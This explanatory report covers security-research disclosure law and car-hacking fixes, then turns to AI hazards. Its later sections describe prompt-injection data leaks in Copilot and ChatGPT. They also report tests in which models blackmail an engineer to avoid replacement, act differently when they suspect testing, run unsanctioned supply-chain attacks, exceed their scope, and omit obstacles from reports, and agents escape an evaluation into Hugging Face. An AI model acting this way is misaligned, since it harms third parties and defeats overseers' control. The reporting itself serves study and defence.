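An **immobiliser** stops a car from starting unless a chip in the key proves that it is genuine. Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of Birmingham studied the Megamos Crypto chip, which Volkswagen and other carmakers used. Verdult and Garcia had also worked on the Mifare paper.

The researchers needed the chip's algorithm, which its owner, Thales, claimed as a trade secret. A laboratory could have recovered it from the chip for about €50,000. The researchers instead bought Tango Programmer, a €1,000 Bulgarian product for making car keys, and worked out the algorithm from its software. They found three weaknesses. Two came from secret keys that were poorly chosen and updated, and the third was in the algorithm's design.

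The researchers told the chip's maker, EM, in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013. It sued the researchers and their universities, and on 25 June Mr Justice Birss of the High Court in London issued an injunction against publishing the algorithm.

The judge reasoned in two steps, according to motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). First, he thought Thales or Volkswagen would probably win at trial. English law had allowed people to take apart a product they had bought, but he thought the Bulgarian software's origins were murky and that the researchers should have realised it might contain a stolen secret. Second, he recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against the risk of car crime, citing "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as Communications of the ACM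 quotes him.

The judge said he would have refused the injunction if its purpose had been to spare Volkswagen embarrassment. The researchers could still announce that they had broken the chip. But he criticised them for refusing a June request from EM and the supplier Delphi to remove one definition from the paper. He called their talk of responsible disclosure "a self-justification", according to Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*.

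The researchers withdrew the paper. Verdult still spoke at the conference but did not describe the flaw in the algorithm. The researchers also published a cryptographic hash of the withheld paper, a kind of fingerprint that would later let them prove they had written it in 2013.

The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson criticised the ruling in an article that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. They said the judge had missed that responsible disclosure works because the researcher sets a publication date at the start and keeps to it. By their account, researchers usually allow six months for hardware flaws, and this team had allowed nine. EM had not passed the warning on to Volkswagen, so the carmaker had less than three months. The judge accepted that this was hardly the researchers' fault, but it made Volkswagen's request for more time easier to understand.

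Ross Anderson of Cambridge objected that the order wouldn't stop what criminals were already doing, since Tango Programmer was on sale. motorlaw replied that Volkswagen and Thales now knew about the weakness and could fix it.

Over the next two years, they fixed only part of the flaw. When the paper appeared in August 2015, the team wrote that they understood the two key-related attacks had been dealt with (quoted in SOLV, 2015), but they didn't claim the same for the algorithm. Tom's Guide's *The Hack Volkswagen Didn't Want Car Thieves to See* reported that there was no easy fix, though a thief would need access to both the car and its key.

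According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), Volkswagen agreed to let the paper appear once the team had cut one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations. This suggests that a compromise might have been possible in 2013, although the 2015 cut may have been smaller than the one EM and Delphi had requested.

### Why did the Dutch and English courts disagree?

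The Dutch and English courts both had to weigh free expression, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, against the danger of helping criminals. The Dutch court attributed the damage to the flawed chip, while the English judge was more concerned with what thieves might do with the paper.

The cases also differed in their facts. Volkswagen could argue that the researchers had probably obtained the algorithm through somebody else's wrongdoing. That argument would have been much weaker if they had paid a laboratory to examine the chip, and the judge might have had to let them publish. The judge also thought he was ordering only a small cut to the paper, whereas NXP wanted to stop the article.

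| Case | Main legal claim | Order | Delay | Repaired meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, 2001 | Copyright law and contract | None, only a threat | Under four months | No known repair; SDMI adopted none of the technologies |
| Lynn, 2005 | Copyright and trade secrets | Permanent injunction, after the talk | None | Yes, before the talk |
| MIT students, 2008 | Computer misuse | Temporary order, lifted after ten days | Ten days, but they missed the conference | No |
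| Radboud, 2008 | Harm from publication | Refused | None | New chip, but old cards stayed in use |
| Volkswagen, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Injunction | Two years | Two of three weaknesses, by the researchers' understanding |

The delay didn't produce a complete repair in any of these cases. That doesn't prove that secrecy never helps, because flaws that companies quietly repaired during an agreed delay wouldn't end up in court. Companies can also sue for reasons other than keeping a flaw secret. St. Jude, for example, sued for defamation over a report that was already public.

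### Was the Jeep hack a crime?

When FCA US announced the Jeep recall in July 2015, it said that remote manipulation of a vehicle "if unauthorized, constitutes criminal action". Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix* (2015) took this to imply that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had broken the law. But they had hacked their own Jeep with the driver's consent, which is hard to call unauthorised. They took a greater legal risk when they scanned Sprint's network for other people's vehicles, because they didn't have the owners' permission. They had also altered the radio's copyrighted software, which raised the question of whether they had violated the DMCA. Nobody prosecuted or sued them.

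### How the law loosened

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions to the DMCA every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In October 2015, despite objections from carmakers, the Librarian allowed good-faith security research on cars, consumer devices including voting machines, and certain medical devices. Researchers had to use lawfully acquired devices and work in a controlled setting. The exemption took effect immediately for voting machines and a year later for the rest.

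The Librarian of Congress widened the exemption for security research in 2018, so that it no longer depended on the type of device. In 2021 the Librarian dropped a condition that had denied protection to anyone whose research broke some other law.

These exemptions cover breaking a lock but not distributing tools for breaking it. Felten's opponents objected to what his paper would reveal, so it isn't clear that the exemptions would have helped him.

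In May 2022, the Justice Department revised its policy on computer misuse, telling federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to make products safer. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and it wouldn't have prevented the MBTA's civil suit against the MIT students.

In December 2025 Portugal went further by exempting security researchers from punishment under its cybercrime law if they meet strict conditions. They must report the flaw promptly, seek no payment beyond their normal professional earnings, and avoid disrupting the system or using methods such as phishing. The same month, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

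Researchers still report that the law deters them. *Above the Parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) studied researchers' experiences of legal risk and concluded that broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith work. Lawfare quotes an anonymous researcher who was confronted by armed police after emailing people a warning about a security incident. Such accounts can't show how often this happens, and talks that researchers never propose are even harder to count.

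### Can researchers test AI systems without permission?

A researcher can buy a Jeep and take it apart at home, but the most capable commercial AI models mostly run on their developers' own computers. To test one, a researcher has to open an account and accept the company's terms. Some developers let anyone download their models, which makes those models much easier to test independently.

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a DMCA exemption for research into bias, harmful output and other problems in generative AI. Supporters feared that getting around a model's safeguards, or opening a new account after a ban, might violate the law's ban on breaking digital locks. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protection for such research. But the Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it that October. The office acknowledged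 that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over access to their services, which an exemption wouldn't change. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better able to act.

The office had a good point about the cause, since an exemption from the DMCA can't make a company restore a closed account. In late 2023 the image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that it could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. It also banned the replacement accounts he opened to continue testing it.

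In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour, meaning protection for people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research. Under the technical one, companies would not close researchers' accounts for it, and independent reviewers such as universities could help decide who qualified. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. But someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model can claim to be a researcher, and their first few requests may look like a real researcher's. Independent review would help, but it would also slow the research.

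OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but these policies mainly cover ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other users' data. Their general terms are stricter about testing how the models behave. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into producing harmful output, without the company's authorisation. Both companies have also invited selected outsiders to do this kind of testing.

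In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws to companies, published a standard promise for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise is voluntary, so it protects researchers only from companies that have adopted it.

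## Did the fixes remove the demonstrated flaw or its cause?

Companies that responded to a demonstration often blocked the attack researchers had shown but left the underlying design alone. Cars are the clearest example. The 2015 recall stopped strangers from reaching Jeeps over the mobile network, but a device that got onto the Jeep's CAN bus by another route could still send commands to the steering and brakes. Carmakers have mostly changed that design only in new models, and some of the new designs also have gaps.

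### What the Jeep update changed

According to FCA US, the update's two main changes were to stop the radio from listening for outside commands by default and to make its firewall refuse outside connections unless a rule allowed them.

NHTSA judged the recall by whether a remote attacker could still affect the car's controls. That was a sensible test, but it didn't cover what an attacker could do after getting in some other way. FCA US listed no change to the CAN bus, where control units still acted on messages without checking who had sent them.

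### What could Miller and Valasek still do in 2016?

In August 2016 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek returned to the Black Hat conference with the same Jeep. The year before, their most dangerous commands had worked only at low speed, partly because the car's own control units kept sending genuine messages, and a system that received contradictory messages could shut down.

This time the researchers put a control unit into the mode it uses for installing software, which took it offline, and then sent their own commands in its place, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*. They could now turn the steering wheel at any speed and use the cruise control to make the car accelerate. The security news site Threatpost reports that they could also apply the parking brake while the car was moving and keep it on. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new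 and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes a video in which the Jeep turned hard enough to leave skid marks, and another turn that put it in a ditch.

The attack needed a wired connection inside the car. FCA US said the researchers had plugged a computer into the diagnostic port, while Kerner (2016) reports in *Car Hackers Return to Black Hat to Reveal New Flaws* that they got in through the USB port.

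Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016) reprints FCA US's full reply. The company said the researchers had found no new remote way into its vehicles, and that the attack took expert knowledge and prolonged access to the car. It also said its records showed the Jeep had received the recall update, but somebody seemed to have reinstalled older software. The researchers told *Wired* that the newer software was unlikely to stop them. They also disputed the company's claim that the 2015 fixes ruled out a remote version.

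Some security specialists sided with FCA US. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) quotes the site's columnist Violet Blue as saying that a hack that needs the target's informed consent is no public danger. Jeep owners did not face a new remote threat, but the researchers argued that anyone who had found the 2015 route and kept it secret could have combined it with the 2016 commands.

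Another company's product could also open a remote route into a car. Some insurers give drivers a wireless device that plugs into the diagnostic port, and in August 2015 a team from UC San Diego operated a Corvette's brakes by sending text messages to one of these devices. FCA US warned owners that some of them had little or no security.

### Three ways to protect the controls

Engineers can limit what an attacker does after getting into a car in three main ways:

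- A **gateway** is a computer that sits between the car's internal networks and passes on only permitted messages. The radio might be allowed to read the car's speed but not to command the steering.
- With **message authentication**, the sender adds a short code to each message, which it calculates from a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ.
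- With **code signing**, a control unit installs new software only if the software carries the maker's digital signature.

In 2015, the second chip in the Jeep's radio acted as a kind of gateway, but it accepted any software Miller and Valasek gave it. Miller wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019) that if the chip had checked for a signature, they would probably have given up and shown only that they could take over the radio. He also wanted cars to detect attacks. He and Valasek had attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, and it never reported a problem to its maker.

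Carmakers can sometimes add code signing to cars already on the road. In 2016 Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, took over a Tesla Model S by reprogramming its gateway, and Tesla then added code signing. Tesla controlled much of its own software and could update its cars over the air, which few other carmakers could do at the time.

Message authentication is much harder to add later. The code depends on three things besides the key:

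code = MAC(secret key, message subject, data, counter)

A message authentication code (MAC) is the result of a standard calculation that nobody can practically reproduce without the key. The calculation includes a counter that changes with every message, so replaying a recorded message won't work. An ordinary CAN message holds at most 8 bytes, and a common arrangement uses 3 for the code and 1 for part of the counter, which leaves 4 for data. A forger would guess a 3-byte code correctly about once in 16.8 million tries, but to send more than 4 bytes of data, the carmaker has to split it into more messages or move to a newer network that carries longer ones.

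The control units also need somewhere safe to store keys, and garages need a way to give keys to replacement parts. A unit that requires codes will ignore an older unit that doesn't send them, so the carmaker has to change all the units that communicate with each other at the same time, and they often come from different suppliers. This is far easier when designing a new generation of cars. Ford introduced an encrypted design with its 2021 models, according to autoevolution's *Porsche Will Discontinue ICE-Powered Macan in Europe Due to Cybersecurity Concerns*, more than ten years after the first university paper.

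Carmakers can't remove the diagnostic port, because the law requires cars to have an interface to the internal network (Foster and Koscher, 2015). Starting at about the 2018 model year, FCA US fitted many vehicles with a gateway that blocks commands from unregistered diagnostic tools. The gateway was the closest FCA came to an architectural fix for the Jeep hack, but it protected only people who bought the newer vehicles.

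### Which rules require carmakers to manage security?

The main international rule is UN Regulation 155, which took effect in January 2021. Countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan, approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. itemis' *UNECE R155* explains that a carmaker has to pass two separate assessments, one of how the company finds and deals with security risks from development until the cars are in use, and one of each vehicle type.

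In the EU the rule has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one control unit, and some highly automated quad bikes, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) doesn't prescribe a particular design. An annex lists malicious CAN messages among the threats, but says only that carmakers should consider measures to detect them. A carmaker can therefore get approval without authenticating every message.

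Even so, the rule drove some old designs off the market. DispatchLIVE's *End of the road for the petrol Porsche 718 and Macan in Europe* (2024) reported that Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan, Boxster and Cayman in the EU because compliance would have meant redeveloping their electrical systems. Volkswagen dropped its Up small car and an older van. Its brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, told a news agency that the alternative was "a completely new electronic architecture", which would cost too much, according to the German broadcaster DW. But Porsche told Auto Express (2023) that the petrol Macan could stay on sale longer outside the EU. The rule also did not change the cars that customers had already bought.

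Another gap is security after a model goes out of production, the subject of a paper Germany submitted to the UN working group in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany also asked what happens when a carmaker closes down and can no longer support its vehicles.

The United States has no equivalent. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator checks security before a model goes on sale. NHTSA published voluntary advice in 2016 and updated it in 2022, and it can still seek a recall if a flaw makes a car unsafe. The car security bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced on the day of the *Wired* article never became law. A 2025 Commerce Department rule restricts connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, but it does not require brake units to check the messages they receive.

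China is not a party to Regulation 155 but has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and, from January 2028, will also apply to types already approved. It sets technical requirements for the vehicle as well as for the company, including controls on messages passing between parts of the vehicle's internal network.

### Did the Jeep lead to these rules?

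Engineers were working on the technical remedies before the Jeep hack. EVITA, a European research project that included carmakers and suppliers, began designing secure hardware for control units in 2008, two years before the first university paper. AUTOSAR, an industry body that sets standards for car software, published a method for authenticating messages in 2014.

The UN set up a task force on vehicle security in December 2016, 17 months after the recall, and adopted binding rules, Regulation 155, in June 2020. SecurityWeek credits Miller, Valasek and others with making the industry and authorities take security seriously, and UC San Diego credits its 2010 paper with leading to new standards. Neither cites a UN document that gives a demonstration as its reason. The Jeep hack probably made regulators act sooner, and the standards work gave them requirements to adopt. The hack clearly wasn't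 enough by itself, because the United States, where it happened, still has no such rule.

### What have later attacks shown?

In 2025, researchers from PCAutomotive presented a remote attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf, a car with newer protections. Evdokimov and Motspan write in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* that the team built a working test bench from Leaf electronics bought on eBay and at a Budapest junkyard. The team got into the entertainment system over Bluetooth, which worked only if the driver had a particular menu open. After that, they could open the doors, sound the horn and turn the steering wheel over the internet.

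The Leaf had the right kind of architecture, with a gateway and signed software for the chip that sends CAN messages, but Nissan left gaps in it. The gateway let a large block of diagnostic messages through to the networks that control driving, and the researchers exploited a programming mistake to take over the chip without replacing its software.

News of the flaws was also slow to reach the supplier, Bosch. The researchers warned Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the flaws in January 2024. When the researchers contacted Bosch's security team in September 2024, the team said Nissan had told it nothing.

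Cars can also be attacked through their makers' websites. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers found that they could unlock, start and track millions of Kias using only a licence plate number, because Kia's servers didn't properly check who was sending the commands. Later that year Curry and Shubham Shah gained similar control of Subarus through a website for employees. Kia took about two months to fix its flaw and Subaru about a day. Neither attack touched the steering or brakes, and a better CAN bus wouldn't have prevented either, because the cars received what looked like genuine commands from the company. Each company could protect every car by repairing its own servers.

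Thieves have exploited the CAN bus itself. In 2022 they stole a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a car security researcher in London, using a device that connects to the bus from outside the car. The device sends a false message that a valid key is present, and the car unlocks and starts. Tabor investigated the theft with Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs. In *The CAN Injection Attack*, Tindell warns that such a device can defeat even hardware designed to detect and destroy forged CAN messages. Message authentication would help because the thieves don't have the cryptographic key.

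Trend Micro's *A Vulnerability In Modern Automotive Standards and How We Exploited It* describes a 2017 attack that can switch off a device on the network by abusing how the CAN standard handles errors. Authentication wouldn't stop it, because the attack works without a forged command and so gives receivers no false message to reject. The company called the flaw "fundamentally hard to solve" because it lies in the standard.

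### When was a narrow fix enough?

The other cases range from no fix at all to a change of design:

| Case | Furthest outcome | What happened to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Block, at some utilities | Relay devices or new settings stop the attack where utilities use them, but the weakness remains elsewhere |
| GM Impala | Repair | GM closed the route by phone, but the cars kept the same CAN bus |
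| Medtronic insulin pumps | Repair, by replacement | Patients who kept an old pump kept the flaw |
| St. Jude pacemakers | Repair, for an unknown share of patients | Updated pacemakers reject equipment that can't prove it is authorised |
| Dutch, Californian and Virginian voting machines | Redesign | All or most voters moved to paper ballots, which officials can check without trusting software |
| Georgia voting machines | Block, for ballot secrecy only | The state withholds some records but hasn't installed the security update statewide |
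| Firesheep | Redesign | Default HTTPS encrypts the cookies that attackers copied |
| GPS spoofing | Acknowledgement | Civil GPS signals still carry no proof of origin |

A narrow fix can be enough if it reaches nearly every unit and few attackers would gain from finding another way in. The Jeep update met both conditions, since it reached about 99 per cent of the recalled vehicles by FCA US's count and a criminal earns nothing by crashing a stranger's car from another city. Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious remote attack on those Jeeps.

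It is a poor answer when there are many ways in. Tadayoshi Kohno made this point in UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms*, saying an attacker "only needs to find one way". Suppose a car has five hidden ways in, and attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in a given year:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Closing one of the five lowers the chance to about 34 per cent. If a gateway instead blocked nine in ten attacks from reaching the brakes, the chance of a successful attack on the brakes would fall to about 5 per cent with all five still open. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why engineers prefer to protect the controls themselves.

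Car theft also doesn't meet the condition about motive. Thieves can sell a stolen RAV4, so they have a good reason to look for a new method whenever a carmaker blocks an old one.

### Does a vivid demonstration draw effort to the wrong place?

The day after the *Wired* article, Hackett warned that the stunt could overshadow the message. There is some evidence that the stunt narrowed the response. IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a 2016 notice from the FBI's internet crime centre, gives NHTSA's reasons for treating the Jeep flaw as an unreasonable risk, including the number of vehicles, the access to critical controls, and the high likelihood of an attack because the researchers were about to publish. By that reasoning, a flaw is most likely to prompt a recall when researchers are about to explain it in public. The unauthenticated CAN bus in millions of other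 cars did not meet the same test.

Carmakers also dismissed the 2013 and 2016 demonstrations because the attacker had to be physically connected to the car. Thieves later showed that they could make a physical connection without much difficulty.

Without the Jeep demonstration, carmakers might have done even less, since FCA US had been closing the port only in new cars. Tesla's response to Keen Security Lab shows that a company can add a broader defence after a single exploit if it can update its cars.

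Miller complained that too few researchers had followed him. He and Valasek had published more than 300 pages and all their tools, hoping that others would examine more cars, but in 2019 he knew of only one group doing similar work. California's 2007 voting machine review largely avoided this problem because it covered three makers' systems at once, and Debra Bowen could restrict their use without waiting for each maker to patch the exploits.

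## What carries over to demonstrations of AI hazards?

Developers can fix an ordinary data leak in an AI product about as fast as a bug on a website, because the product runs on their own servers. They have a harder time when a staged test shows a model doing something harmful that nobody asked for. They can make the behaviour rarer or decide not to release the model, but nobody knows how to remove the behaviour completely.

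Most of these products run on **large language models**, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An **AI agent** is one of these models connected to tools that let it send email, run commands or browse the web.

### A leak in Microsoft's Copilot

In 2025 the company Aim Security found that it could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, by emailing an employee. Copilot followed instructions in the email, gathered other data it had access to, and put that data into a web request that the attacker could read. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind to need no click from the user.

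Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim reported it privately and Microsoft fixed its servers before the public heard about it, which is close to the best order of events in CERT/CC's model. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. No regulator ordered the fix, and it reached every customer at once because there were no installed copies to update.

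OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar flaw that year. Hidden text in an email could make its research agent search a person's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer might have kept no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

Both repairs were quick compared with those for cars and pacemakers, but they were also narrow. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email containing instructions that Copilot followed, but the victim had to click a link before any data was sent out. A year later, EchoLeak extracted data without a click.

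### Can anyone remove prompt injection?

All three attacks used **prompt injection**, in which an AI follows text it reads as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can add a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text separately, marked as data, so that the database never treats it as a command.

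Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next piece of text. The agency therefore thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's concern that people who confuse the two attacks will leave their systems exposed.

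The agency prefers to think of the AI as a "confused deputy", a program with authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. The Record quotes the agency's advice that prompt injection is a "residual risk" that organisations must manage through careful design, which might mean limiting what they use AI for. Its author admitted that one fix they had proposed on social media would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

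Developers broadly agree. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company's claims for newer models are comparative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra, its main model of autumn 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful progress, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a defence stops 99 malicious emails in 100, and an attacker sends 100 that differ enough to count as separate attempts:

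chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The more dependable approach is to limit the damage an AI can do after it obeys a malicious email, much as a gateway in a car stops a hacked radio from commanding the brakes. For example, a company could give an assistant that reads strangers' emails no way to send data out. But people want agents because they can read mail and act on it, so this restriction makes the product less useful.

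### Blackmail at a fictional company

In a staged test of behaviour, nobody breaks in. Researchers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does.

Anthropic published the best-known example in May 2025. It gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". In one version the emails described the replacement as sharing the model's values, and Claude still attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

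A month later Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers. It gave them harmless business goals and the ability to send email on their own, then threatened them with replacement or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with their goals. According to Anthropic's highlights, reposted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer acted maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

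The rates depended heavily on the set-up. Directly instructing one model not to do such things reduced its rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

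TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) called the study a wake-up call for developers, a phrase also used about the car papers and the drone test. But the finding didn't delay the model, since Anthropic published it in the document that accompanied the release. The company published its test code for others to use, and later reported that newer Claude models no longer resorted to blackmail in these scenarios. That is a real improvement if it extends to other situations, but closer to a narrow fix if the newer models have only learned to recognise this kind of scenario.

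### The attack that nobody requested

In a **supply-chain attack**, the attacker tampers with software that other people install. Earlier in 2026, AI agents had carried out such attacks on real organisations while taking cybersecurity tests. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model would do the same.

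In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and simulated everything around it with other language models, so none of its actions reached a real computer. AISI also switched off OpenAI's **classifiers**, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

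GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

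Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main reservation was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

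Astra did much worse than Sol in the government's tests but much better in OpenAI's own. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares the two sets of results. In OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope, Astra's failure rate was 0 per cent and Sol's was 48 per cent. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, OpenAI counted 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 by Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because they come from different situations, but a customer who saw only one would be misled. Socket sells security products for open-source software, so it has an interest in the subject, though the figures are OpenAI's and AISI's.

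By the time AISI published its results on 28 September, OpenAI had been rolling out Astra for more than three weeks. That same day, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. NPR attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. Both announcements concern the same kind of problem, but there is no public evidence that AISI's test prompted OpenAI's decision.

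OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had faulted GPT-6.1 for not "staying within scope and authorization" as well as it wanted. It's hard to tell how far the new version solved this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend. They were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The seven weeks may therefore have brought the new model back to roughly the standard of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and which AISI had tested.

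### Did real incidents do more than staged tests?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember the event as "the first true AI safety incident".

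| 2026 | What happened | Staged or real? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Real, but it began in a test | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in August |
| August | AISI discloses that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its tests | Real, but it began in a test | AISI changes how it runs evaluations |
| September | An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access through a configuration error | Real, during training | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October, then resumes without internet access |
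| September | OpenAI's internal tests find that GPT-6.1 Astra falls short | Staged | OpenAI cancels the release and ships GPT-6.2 seven weeks later |
| September | AISI publishes its simulated supply-chain attacks | Staged | No change that OpenAI has publicly attributed to the test |
| December | OpenAI models break into AISI's hardened test network | Staged | The UK's cyber agency tells organisations to reassess their risks |

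Real incidents preceded both training pauses, but the cause of the August pause is hard to determine. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributes it to risks that OpenAI had found in the forthcoming Astra, while other coverage emphasised Hugging Face. Both probably contributed.

Laboratory results also had some effect on their own, because OpenAI had written rules about them in advance. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI's model broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the computer, and found a chain of flaws in a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the company's own framework, that meant extra safeguards during development and before release, whether or not an attacker had used the model. NHTSA didn't have a comparable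 written threshold for hacking when Miller and Valasek sent in their Jeep report.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a staged test can stop a product without a regulator. But the test may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI announced the decision two months after the Hugging Face incident, about a week after the September incident and the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump about AI. The same test results might have counted for less in 2025, though that is a guess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year along with its blackmail results, before there had been any incident like the Hugging Face one.

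Some of the real incidents were also staged tests that went wrong. AISI said in August that it had run seven models through two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that affected the real world. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and that AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them which uses were allowed. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports AISI's view that the case shows a model can cause harm without anyone deliberately misusing it.

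The Jeep test had a milder version of this problem. It put other drivers at risk without their consent, but Miller and Valasek decided when to cut the transmission, whereas AISI's staff didn't know that their agents would contact strangers.

### A hardened network that lasted 15 hours

AISI's December test resembles Aurora more than the Jeep, because the people who have to act don't make the product. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through.

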